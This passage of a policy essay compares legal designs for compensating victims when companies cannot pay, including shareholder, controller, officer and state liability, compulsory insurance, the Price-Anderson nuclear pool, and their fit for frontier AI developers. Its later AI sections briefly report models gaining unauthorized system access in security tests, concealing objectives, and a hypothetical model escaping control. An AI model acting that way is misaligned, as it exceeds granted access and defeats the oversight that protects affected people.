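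The owner of a state-owned company can probably pay but may be hard to sue. A government that held all the shares would owe the full $40 billion under either kind of rule, but foreign governments are immune from many lawsuits in American courts. In a 1983 case about a Cuban state bank, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let Cuban law decide whether the bank was separate from its government. The Court reasoned, in a passage Hansmann and Kraakman quote, that otherwise a state could "violate with impunity the rights of third parties". The case helps a claimant argue that the government owes the money, but it does not force payment. LoPucki's exclusion rule might force payment if the country's companies sold enough in the United States.

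### Liability for controllers at fault and for officers

Lo (2025), in *Liabilities of Controlling Shareholders for a Company's Torts*, proposes a narrower rule under which controlling shareholders would be liable only for torts that cause injury or death, and only if they were themselves at fault. The rule adapts existing legal ideas of due diligence, so a controller who took proper care would presumably not be liable.

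In the Baltimore bridge collapse, this rule could have helped the families of the six workers who died if the ship's owner had been unable to pay, but it would not have helped Maryland replace the bridge. The rule avoids the objection that shareholders should not pay for what someone else did. But victims would go unpaid whenever the controller had been careful.

*Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability* (Glynn 2004) argues that any rule aimed at controlling shareholders would fail, because investors would restructure their companies or reduce their stakes until they no longer qualified. Public companies might then lose large, long-term shareholders who keep managers in check. Glynn would instead make a company's highest-ranking officers liable for torts that the company cannot pay for, whether or not they were personally at fault. Every company has at least one person in charge, so someone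 would be liable even if ownership were dispersed.

The rule is meant more to make the officers insist on enough insurance and capital than to collect from them. Glynn argues that courts could adopt it without new legislation by extending the principle that employers are liable for their employees' torts. That would be a large extension, since the officers are employees too.

Hansmann and Kraakman rejected officers' liability in 1991. Without insurance, they expected managers to spend too much on safety or, more likely, to resign. Alternatively, a company might pay a very high salary to someone with few assets who would accept the risk of bankruptcy. Glynn replies that modern executives are highly paid and can change jobs easily, and that tying their pay to the company's performance would keep them from becoming too cautious. This makes excessive caution less of a worry for ordinary accidents,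 but almost no executive could cover the $40 billion shortfall.

### Making the state of incorporation pay

*Incorporating Responsibility* (Verstein 2024) proposes that the state that incorporated a company, rather than its shareholders or victims, should bear the tort losses the company cannot cover. If a Delaware corporation could not pay its tort victims, Delaware would pay them.

Verstein argues that states sell incorporation and profit from rules whose costs fall on strangers. Delaware earns about $2 billion a year from this business. If liability passed to the state, shareholders might take just as many risks, but the state would have a reason to restrain them. According to The Regulatory Review's *Passing Liability to States of Incorporation*, Verstein suggests that states could charge riskier companies higher fees, require them to hold insurance or capital, or recover the money from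 shareholders and officers. States could experiment with these rules and would bear the cost of their own mistakes.

Space law provides a precedent. Under a convention that 98 countries have ratified, a country that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if a private company owns it.

Verstein calculates that a $1 billion bill would cost each Delaware resident about $1,000, or roughly half their share of a year's incorporation fees. Most failed companies would cost far less. A typical one might be a petrol station that closes without cleaning up its site. The proposal is attractive for such companies because victims would have a single, solvent payer and investors would keep limited liability. But a $40 billion shortfall would cost nearly $40,000 per resident and take twenty years of fees to pay, so the state might need rescuing itself. States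 are also unlikely to volunteer for this responsibility, so Congress would probably have to impose it.

### How the designs compare

The table gives a rough judgment of each design, on the assumption that a federal statute provides the court procedures needed for the rules on shareholders and controllers.

| Who owes | Deterrence | Compensation | Cost of collection | Ease of evasion | Effect on small investors |
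|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shareholders, pro rata (Hansmann and Kraakman) | Strong if share prices reflect the danger | Potentially the highest | High | Moderate, mainly through foreign or poor shareholders | They owe a small part |
| Shareholders able to control (Mendelson) | Strong up to the controller's wealth; none with dispersed owners | Limited by the controller's wealth | Low | Fairly easy, by reducing stakes | Protected |
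| Anyone in actual control (LoPucki) | Similar, but reaches control without shares | Limited by the controller's wealth | Low at home, higher abroad | Harder for people who need the US market | Protected |
| Controlling shareholders at fault (Lo) | Encourages care, but not avoiding harmful projects | Only injury and death, and only with fault | Moderate, because of disputes over fault | Fairly easy, by reducing stakes | Protected |
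| Top officers (Glynn) | Strong, perhaps excessive | Small unless it leads to more insurance | Low | Possible, by hiring managers with few assets | Protected |
| State of incorporation (Verstein) | Depends on what states require | High, except in the largest disasters | Low | Possible, by incorporating abroad | Protected, except as taxpayers |

The proposals differ least on wholly owned subsidiaries. Hansmann and Kraakman, Mendelson and LoPucki would all make a parent company pay whatever its subsidiary could not, and a parent is a single defendant that is usually easy to find. The case for changing the law is strongest here, because plants polluted more after the Supreme Court gave their parent companies more protection. Parent liability would end the practice of isolating a dangerous plant in a subsidiary with $20 million. But if the parent also ran out of money, only pro rata liability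 would make its shareholders pay the rest, unless one of them controlled the parent.

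## Proposals to keep limited liability but require money behind the risk

Making owners pay works only if they can be found after a disaster and have enough money. An alternative is to keep shareholders protected, but let a company do something dangerous only if the money to pay for any harm is already in place. Many countries already apply this rule to drivers, who must have insurance before they take a car on the road.

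A rule like this can compensate victims without making companies more careful. A fund that pays every claim in full does little for safety if companies pay the same amount into it no matter how they behave.

### Minimum assets, bonds, insurance and industry funds

A minimum asset requirement bars a company from a dangerous activity unless it has assets worth more than a set amount. A bond is a deposit, or a guarantee from a bank or insurer, that the government holds until the company has met its obligations. Compulsory insurance replaces a possible large loss with a regular premium. An industry fund collects money from every company in an industry and pays victims when one of them cannot.

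The table applies these rules to the earlier example, in which a company with $1 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The company could halve that chance or build a containment system that cuts the harm to $5 billion. Premiums equal the insurer's expected payout.

| Requirement | Halving the risk saves the company | Containing the harm saves the company | Victims collect, of $50 billion |
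|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | nothing | $1 billion |
| Minimum assets of $10 billion | $50 million | $50 million | $10 billion |
| Full insurance, priced by precautions | $250 million | $450 million | $50 billion |
| Full insurance at a flat price | nothing | nothing | $50 billion |
| $2 billion of insurance, priced by precautions | $15 million | nothing | $3 billion |
| Industry fund that pays what the company cannot | $5 million | nothing | $50 billion |

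A minimum asset requirement makes a company care about losses only up to the required amount. Simkovic adds that it keeps out capable newcomers with little money, though this matters less if the requirement covers only activities already known to be dangerous. Theorists disagree about whether insurance is better. According to Trout's summary of their work, minimum assets may suit companies that mainly control how likely an accident is, while insurance may suit those that mainly control how bad it is.

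A cash bond gives a company about as much reason to be careful as a requirement to hold the same amount in assets, but the company's owners cannot pay the bond money out as dividends. Bonds work best when the cost is predictable, as with sealing an oil well. They are a poor way to prepare for an unlikely $50 billion disaster, because the company would have to leave $50 billion idle for as long as the danger lasted.

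Insurance gives the company the best incentives in the table, but only if the insurer can see the company's precautions and adjust the premium to match. Otherwise it creates moral hazard: the company has less reason to be careful because someone else will pay. Compulsory insurance made small Texas oil producers more careful, but their accidents were familiar and fairly small. Nobody sells $50 billion of cover, and Trout estimates that a company can buy $20 billion at most.

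Simkovic points out that insurers prefer risks they can measure from past losses, and exclude many others. Compulsory insurance also moves the judgment-proof problem to the insurer, which may itself be unable to pay. The American insurer AIG needed federal support in 2008 because it had taken on so much mortgage risk.

The American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, an industry fund, gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so a careful company pays as much per barrel as a careless one. Trout expects that such funds will not improve safety and thinks they are reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

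### Simkovic's charge for limited liability

Simkovic proposes that companies either pay a regular charge for limited liability or give it up. The charge would start at 4 to 5% of a company's revenue or spending, whichever is higher, so that a young company with no customers would still pay. A company with $2 billion of revenue and $3 billion of spending would owe $120 million to $150 million a year.

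The government would then learn from the companies' choices. Suppose 90 out of 100 chemical companies pay the charge, but only 10 out of 100 accounting firms do. People who know the chemical industry evidently think the protection is worth more than the charge. The government would raise the charge for chemical companies, lower it for accounting firms, and keep adjusting until roughly half the companies in each industry paid, or somewhat more if investors were risk-averse. Regulators would also know which industries to study.

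A company could try to keep the charge low by pretending not to value limited liability, but it alone would bear the cost of going without protection, while its competitors would share the benefit of a lower charge. This discourages the pretence, though Simkovic concedes in a footnote that companies in a very small or concentrated industry could collude.

A more basic weakness is that the charge would not reward a company for its own precautions. A company that pays it owes the same amount with or without a containment system. The charge could still shrink dangerous industries and draw regulators' attention to them. The starting rate is also hard to justify, because it comes from Simkovic's estimate of all the harm that businesses do not pay for, much of which has nothing to do with limited liability.

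### How the Price-Anderson Act pays for nuclear accidents

Nuclear power is the most developed example of requiring money in advance. Insurers at first refused to cover nuclear plants, and Trout reports that they and the power companies insisted on government support. The Price-Anderson Act became law on 2 September 1957. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the act encouraged private investment by capping what each plant's operator could owe the public after an accident. The government originally promised to pay some of the claims, but phased out that promise as the industry took on more of the risk.

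The U.S. Code (2018) requires operators of large nuclear plants to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell, and to join a plan that charges most of its premiums only after a serious accident. The required insurance rose from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society.

If claims exceed that insurance, the owners of all large reactors in the country share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts 95 reactors in this pool, one of which no longer operates. If a court finds that this money may not cover the claims, each owner can owe up to 5% more. The table shows who would pay for an accident that did $50 billion of damage.

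| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| The plant's own liability insurance | $0.5 billion |
| Shared payments of $158 million for each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% on the shared payments | $0.75 billion |
| No source guaranteed | $33.7 billion |

The cap is therefore a little over $16 billion. If damages exceed it, Congress has to consider whether victims need disaster relief, but the Act does not guarantee any, so victims bear the remaining $33.7 billion unless Congress votes for more. Even the guaranteed money may arrive slowly, because owners make the shared payments in annual instalments. A federal court must also approve a plan for dividing the money once payouts pass 15% of the pool.

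The plant's own insurance probably improves safety more than the shared payments do. American Nuclear Insurers, the group that sells it, employs nuclear engineers who inspect the plants, and it sets premiums partly based on what they find. The shared payments are the same for every reactor, no matter how well its owner runs it.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators do not pay for the risk above it. Its size depends on the probability of a severe accident, which nobody knows well. If a reactor had a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, insuring the $84 billion above the cap would cost about $840,000 a year on average, or $8.4 million if the chance were one in 10,000.

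The usual defence of the cap is that a company cannot pay more than it has, even if its liability is unlimited. An operator whose main asset was a ruined reactor might pay its victims far less than $16 billion, so they could be better off with the cap and the pool than with unlimited liability and no pool. This is a good argument for the pool but a weaker one for the cap, because Congress could keep the pool and also let victims claim whatever else the operator owned.

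### Nuclear liability as a model for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for frontier AI developers. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Developers alone would be strictly liable to outsiders for these events. The law would cap their liability and require them to insure against it.

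Making only the developer liable would keep premiums down, because insurers would not have to reserve money for claims against several companies over the same event. Compulsory insurance would counter the winner's curse. The developer that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger, and a premium would make it pay for that risk anyway.

Trout argues that the cap would do little harm to safety if it were well above what developers could pay anyway. Developers can take only so many precautions, so a cap much above $200 billion would probably make them scale back their work rather than take more care. Trout also thinks AI may greatly benefit people who do not pay for it, which would justify keeping premiums affordable.

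Doing less may not be a bad result. The project in the earlier example does more harm than good, but with a cap of $5 billion, full insurance would cost only $50 million, half of what the project earns, so the company would go ahead. If AI deserves a subsidy, the government could pay for it from taxes instead of leaving the cost to the people injured in an accident.

The nuclear record is also less encouraging than it first appears. American Nuclear Insurers already covered Three Mile Island when one of its reactors partly melted down in 1979. The shared payments that Congress added in 1975 had given operators a financial reason to watch each other, but the operators did not set up an effective body to do so until after the accident.

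They then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades them. The industry also formed a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual requires members to join the institute and uses the inspections when setting premiums. When one plant owner ignored the institute's warnings, the institute forced out the owner's senior executives by passing the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation. But it began only after a major accident, and federal regulators could still revoke a licence if peer pressure failed.

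### When insurers reduce risk

In the 2025 article on regulation by insurance, Trout asks more generally when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. Trout works for a company that insures AI products, but the company did not fund the research, and the article includes many cases where insurance failed.

Insurers seem to do the most good where the possible losses are large and rare and the victims are not customers. Customers can punish a company for an unsafe product by buying from someone else, but people living near a chemical plant cannot. Studies suggest that pollution insurance has reduced catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but had little effect on small, frequent pollution and sometimes made it worse.

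People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get much more attention from insurers than smaller ones. Mutuals and specialist insurers tend to prevent more losses than general insurers. An insurer with no competitors also has more reason to pay for safety research, because it can't lose customers to rivals after making them safer.

Insurers do badly when harm takes decades to appear, as it did with asbestos, because the insured company may have closed before the insurer could raise its premiums. They also struggle with dangers nobody has thought of. Life insurers coped fairly well with COVID-19 because they had planned for pandemics. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not planned for long lockdowns and lost heavily.

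Insurance fails worst when an insurer finds it cheaper to avoid liability than to prevent harm. Some cyber insurers, for example, have hired lawyers who keep damaging findings about a breach secret. Negligence rules encourage insurers to avoid liability, because a company can escape payment by showing it met the industry's usual standard, and an insurer covering the whole industry may want to keep that standard low. Trout therefore thinks insurance works best with strict liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has drafted a bill along these lines for frontier AI. It argues that following industry practice should not excuse a developer from paying.

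Trout applied this to frontier AI and was surprised to find that being judgment-proof was not the main problem for losses of up to $20 billion, since companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft could pay that much. Trout puts more weight on the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and competitors' ability to copy safety research without paying for it. Trout also doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion.

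Trout therefore prefers compulsory insurance to minimum assets, but only if lawmakers design it well. A rule that made many AI businesses carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm would achieve little. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could, and the largest companies would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers that they own and that cover only them.

The better rule would apply only to the few most advanced developers and only to named catastrophes. These developers would need at least about $2 billion of cover, with no exclusions for dangers such as biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. They could not use captive insurers, which they would own themselves. Individual insurers would probably refuse to sell that much cover, so the government would encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make insurers create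 a joint pool if the developers did not. Trout favours a mutual because it could borrow engineers from the developers and would return any surplus to them.

This design could help prevent accidents that cost a few billion dollars. It is less useful for much larger ones. An insurer that can lose only $2 billion has no financial reason to pay for a system that cuts the harm from $50 billion to $5 billion, because it would lose $2 billion either way. A judgment-proof company has the same problem. Trout answers that precautions against moderate catastrophes should also help against the worst ones. That is plausible where both have the same causes, such as a model escaping its developer's control, but the insurer still has no reason to prepare for dangers that appear only at a larger scale.

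Setting premiums would also be difficult. Insurers have almost no record of AI catastrophes, so they might base them mainly on a developer's size and the industries that use its models. Trout concedes this, but notes that insurers can also refuse to cover companies that lack particular safeguards, as cyber insurers do.

### Making AI companies cover one another's losses

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a frontier AI developer cannot pay all the damages it owes, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty associations, which charge the remaining insurers when one fails so that the failed insurer's customers still get paid. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from figures such as its computing power and revenue from AI.

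Suppose a developer causes $50 billion of harm and can pay only $10 billion. Four other developers, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, would owe $16 billion, $12 billion, $8 billion and $4 billion of the remaining $40 billion. Friedman hopes this threat would make them watch each other and share safety tools they would otherwise have no reason to give away.

To limit moral hazard, the developer at fault would normally have to run out of money before the others paid. Friedman would allow exceptions if the developer's failure might be dangerous, for example because a less careful company could buy its technology. In that case, the others might lend it the money instead.

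Free-riding is a serious problem for this plan. If the developer in the example had a 1% chance of causing the disaster, a $100 million inspection programme that halved the risk would save the other four a combined $200 million in expected losses. But the largest of them would save only $80 million and the smallest $20 million, so none would pay for the programme alone. They would have to share its cost, probably through a mutual. Friedman points out that large American law firms have formed mutuals despite competing with each other. Nuclear operators are a closer comparison, but it took an accident to get them to cooperate.

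The formula for dividing the debt could also weaken the incentive to be careful, because it relies on computing power and revenue, which measure a developer's size rather than how well it controls its models. A developer that improved its safeguards but stayed the same size would owe the same share of the debt from a rival's disaster.

Cooperation could also turn into collusion. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, reports that frontier developers want to work together to prevent catastrophes but fear breaking competition law. Friedman would remove this obstacle with an explicit exemption for safety agreements. Established companies might use it as an excuse to set standards that newcomers could not afford, so the government would have to monitor the agreements.

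Sharing the debt would also give rivals a reason to hide evidence, since all of them would save money if a court found the first developer not liable. Something similar happened after Three Mile Island, when the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and damaging information about both began to come out. The owner abruptly settled under pressure from other nuclear companies, which wanted to avoid more bad publicity. Peer pressure made nuclear plants safer, but in this case it also kept the public from learning more.

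The plan fails if a disaster costs more than the whole industry can pay. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If all the developers together could raise $300 billion, they would cover less than 2% of a similar loss. They might raise much less, because a catastrophe caused by one AI company would probably make investors sell shares in the others too. The Price-Anderson Act protects nuclear operators by limiting the payment for each reactor, but a similar limit for AI would leave victims with more of the loss.

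Even so, shared liability would leave victims with more money than a single bankrupt developer could pay. But it would add nothing unless courts held the first developer liable, as Friedman acknowledges.

### Paying before a disaster that nobody survives

Ordinary insurance is useless against human extinction, because an insurer would never have to pay a claim and so could sell the cover very cheaply. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has argued for "apocalypse insurance" instead. Before any disaster happened, AI companies would pay everyone whose life they endangered, and safer companies would pay less.

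Soares presents this as a free-market idea. People who fly planes over a house impose a tiny risk on its residents, and could in principle pay the residents for it. If the business is worth enough and the risk is small enough, both sides can gain from the deal. If a company cannot afford a price that people would accept, Soares considers imposing the risk a form of theft.

If people would each accept $100 to bear a one-in-10,000 chance that a new model kills everyone, its developer would owe the world's 8 billion people $800 billion. Halving the risk would save the developer $400 billion. At the same rate, a 1% risk would cost $80 trillion. Soares would let companies pay partly with a share of the wealth they expected their technology to create.

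This would give developers a much stronger reason to prevent extinction than any cover that pays out afterwards, but somebody would have to estimate the risk. Soares suggests prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, but these would work badly here because nobody who bet correctly on extinction could collect the winnings. Some people might also refuse any price, and a developer could not exempt them from the risk.

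Soares does not expect governments to adopt the scheme, and instead advocates a worldwide halt to AI development that states would enforce. Trout suggests that the government charge developers premiums for disasters that no insurer will cover. For extinction, these premiums would amount to a tax, which the government could spend on safety. Collecting this tax would be much easier than paying 8 billion people, but the government would still have to decide how dangerous each developer was.

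## Whether any of these rules fits frontier AI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public in November 2026. The documents it had to publish show roughly how much a leading frontier AI developer could pay after a disaster. It could easily cover $10 billion, but only a fraction of $1 trillion. Rules that make owners pay or buy insurance therefore matter much more for the larger loss, though none of them would produce any money if the disaster killed everyone.

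### What Anthropic could pay

Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors by October and had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with more cash at the end of June. The share sale then raised about $81 billion, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Nearly all of that went to Anthropic, since existing shareholders planned to sell only about 3% of the shares. Anthropic therefore has roughly $200 billion, ten times the most insurance that Trout thinks a company can buy.

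Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than that. Its purchase and lease commitments total $895.4 billion, almost all for computing, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that some payments run until 2045 and that $213.8 billion depends on conditions or can be cancelled.

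Most of these commitments are not debts yet, because Anthropic owes the money only as suppliers provide the computers. But if a disaster stopped it from paying, suppliers could claim compensation for the broken contracts, and unsecured suppliers would share the company's assets with the people it had injured. Suppose the company had $200 billion and owed $1 trillion to victims and $300 billion to unsecured suppliers. Everyone would get about 15 cents on the dollar, so victims would collect $154 billion instead of $200 billion.

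Insurance would not add much. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (EconoFact 2026) cites a report that OpenAI could not buy as much insurance as it might need, and notes that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Setting that money aside would not give victims a new source of payment, because they could already claim against it.

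Insurers have also started to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard exclusions. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August 2026.

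These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, not its developers. They still matter to victims, because a construction firm whose AI tool causes an accident may no longer have an insurer to pay for the harm. Nobody knows yet how widely insurers will apply the exclusions, and older policies that do not mention AI may cover such accidents by default.

### Why owners would lose more than victims could collect

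Anthropic's offering price of $83 a share valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company above $2 trillion, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. They closed at just over $97, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. Its value fell by about $260 billion between the opening and the close, more than all of Anthropic's cash, even though there had been no accident.

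Most of this value is an estimate of future profits, which a disaster could destroy. Mills explains in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) that customers can reduce their usage fairly quickly, while the company must make minimum payments to some suppliers regardless of demand. Missing one obligation could also trigger defaults on others, so lenders could demand early repayment and the company might lose access to its computers. It could try to raise money for compensation by selling new shares, but few people would buy them if the money went straight to victims.

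Consider a simplified example in which a developer has $200 billion in cash and a business that investors value at another $1.5 trillion. It does $1 trillion of harm, after which the business is worth only $100 billion. Victims can collect at most $300 billion, but the shareholders lose $1.7 trillion. If shareholders expect courts to hold the company liable, the prospect of this loss should deter them at least as strongly as having to pay for all the harm.

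The judgment-proof problem is therefore less serious for a developer this valuable than for a small oil producer, at least until the possible harm is well above $1.7 trillion. This depends on careful developers keeping their value. If a careful developer would lose its customers to a faster rival, its shareholders could lose most of the $1.5 trillion either way, and a risky release might look like their best chance. They would be in a similar position if revenue grew too slowly to pay for the promised computers, which Williams considers possible.

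### Harms of $10 billion and $1 trillion

The table shows the most that victims could collect from the simplified developer under each rule, ignoring suppliers' claims. The last column is for limited liability with $20 billion of mandatory insurance.

| Harm | Limited liability | Pro rata liability | Controller liability | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
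| $1 trillion | $300 billion | up to $1 trillion | $300 billion plus what the controllers have | $320 billion |
| Human extinction | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |

The developer can pay $10 billion out of its cash, so its shareholders' liability makes no difference. Victims' compensation depends on whether a court finds the company liable. Well-priced compulsory insurance could still make an accident less likely.

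By contrast, a smaller company, such as a start-up with $500 million, might adapt a powerful model that anyone can download, do the same $10 billion of damage, and leave $9.5 billion unpaid. Rules that apply only to the largest developers would not cover such a company.

In a $1 trillion disaster, pro rata liability could make a very large difference. Shareholders would owe the missing $700 billion, which is about 41% of what their shares were worth before the disaster. Someone who had held $10,000 of shares would lose them and owe another $4,100. That would be painful, but most investors could pay it, because the debt is spread across the shareholders of such a valuable company. Collecting the money would be harder, since a disaster on that scale would probably damage people's other investments too, and some shareholders live abroad.

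Controller liability fits Anthropic badly. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while a separate trust elects most of the board. Neither the founders' company nor the trust has any right to profits through these special shares. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely because they and the employees together can overrule the trust, but a court applying Mendelson's test would still have to decide who had the capacity to control Anthropic.

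The founders could pay very little of $700 billion whatever the court decided, especially if much of their wealth was in Anthropic shares. Making the trustees liable would be worse. Anthropic chose people with no financial interest in the company to help balance profit against its public purpose, and few would stay if they risked personal ruin. Victims would gain almost nothing, and the company would lose a possible safeguard. The strategic business partners who own most of Anthropic's non-voting shares are more likely to be able to pay, but a controller rule would probably exempt them because they have no votes.

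Compulsory insurance would cover only 2% of the $1 trillion. A pool that every developer paid into, like the one for nuclear reactors, could raise more.

### Charging for extinction after a smaller accident

Developers and their shareholders would die in an extinction too, which gives them some reason to prevent it. But each person bears only a tiny part of the total harm. Suppose releasing a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. If a life is worth $10 million, each person's expected loss is $10. An investor who expects to gain $1,000 from the release comes out ahead, although the expected loss to humanity is $80 billion.

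In *The limits of liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes making developers pay for some of this risk before a catastrophe, which might leave no one alive to collect. He would use punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for a victim's actual loss. They would apply in "near miss" cases, where an AI system causes harm small enough for the developer to pay for, but associated with a risk too large for anyone to insure.

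For example, the model might escape its developer's control and do $50 million of damage to a hospital's computers before engineers stop it. If the hospital proved at trial that releasing the model had carried a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the developer would owe $50 million for the damage and another $80 billion for the risk it had imposed on everyone else. The $80 billion comes from valuing each of the 8,000 deaths that such a risk would cause on average at $10 million.

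A company with $200 billion could pay an $80 billion award, and a developer that expected one would have good reason to reduce the risk beforehand. But $80 billion is enough only if every release this dangerous leads to a near miss. If only one in ten did, developers would pay an average of $8 billion per release for a risk that costs $80 billion, so the award would have to be $800 billion. It would also have to be $800 billion if the chance of extinction were one in 100,000. The developer could not pay that much, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

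Weil accepts that the method fails for dangers that give no warning. This problem is especially serious for AI, because a system whose goal was to escape control might behave well until it could succeed. Anthropic told investors that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

Courts would also have to choose a probability, and experts disagree widely about it. According to Nolan, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Others think it is close to zero. Amodei's estimate is for AI in general, not for a single release, but an award based on even a 10% chance would be $8 quadrillion.

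Recent incidents show how difficult the inference could be. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, then changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. A claimant could still argue that a model that does this might one day cause a catastrophe, but the direct harm seems small, and it is hard to say what disaster, if any, nearly happened.

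It is easier to prove that a model caused harm if it escaped than if someone misused it. If a terrorist builds a weapon with a chatbot's advice, the developer can argue that the same information was available elsewhere. Weil also excludes harms with very long causal chains. If a developer publishes details that help its rivals catch up, the leading companies might move faster and take less care, but no court could sensibly trace a later disaster back to that publication.

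American law would need to change as well. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, though a legislature could change that requirement. But the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional, and $80 billion is 1,600 times the hospital's loss. Awards this large would also give developers a strong reason to hide small accidents. Trout suggests a tax on risky releases, which would avoid the constitutional limit on punitive damages and could be collected before any accident happened.

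### What developers owe under current law

American courts have no special rule for frontier AI, so claimants rely mainly on negligence, product liability and consumer-protection law. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* quotes law professor Ryan Calo, who thinks courts are unlikely to make AI developers strictly liable if they see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show that a developer was careless in testing, releasing or monitoring a model, which is difficult while the industry has few settled safety standards against which to judge the developer's conduct.

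Law professor Anat Lior points out that courts can sometimes infer fault from what happened. If a self-driving car runs a red light and injures someone, that person may not need to explain how the software works to prove fault. EconoFact reports that in 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded more than $240 million.

It can also be unclear who should pay when a frontier model causes harm. One company may train the model, another may adapt it and a third may run it before a customer gives it a task, and each can blame the others. Lior thinks the leading developers are often best placed to take primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying the models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

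New European Union product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product. They apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

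These rules cover injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but only individuals can claim. They would help a patient injured by a defective AI system, but not a power company shut down by one. They also leave limited liability unchanged, so although a victim's claim is stronger, the company may still be unable to pay it.

### Bills that would expand or restrict liability

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier AI developers strictly liable for catastrophes. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill covers general-purpose models that could cause such harm and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, a threshold intended to exclude most AI businesses.

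If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could collect the full damages from any of them. This joint and several liability would apply between the companies and would not affect their shareholders. Businesses that merely use or distribute the model would be exempt, and contracts could not require them to cover the developers' losses. A developer that let people download a model would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, even if someone else had modified the model.

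The bill would matter most for harms between $1 billion and what the developer can pay. For larger harms, victims would have a stronger claim but collect no more money, because none of the main provisions requires insurance or makes shareholders pay. The bill would also do little for Weil's proposal, since an accident that did $50 million of damage would usually be too small for the bill to cover. The hospital would still have to prove negligence or use another existing rule.

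Other bills would reduce developers' liability. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make while using the developers' AI tools. In return, developers would have to publish technical information about their models, and they would not be protected if they had been reckless.

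An Illinois bill of 2026, which OpenAI supported, covered the same kind of catastrophe as the Future of Life Institute's. It would protect a frontier developer from liability if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. A developer that had published its reports could therefore do $10 billion of harm through carelessness and owe nothing. When a company can easily pay $10 billion, the choice between these two bills matters far more to victims than any of the proposals about shareholders.

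### Whether liability would slow useful AI

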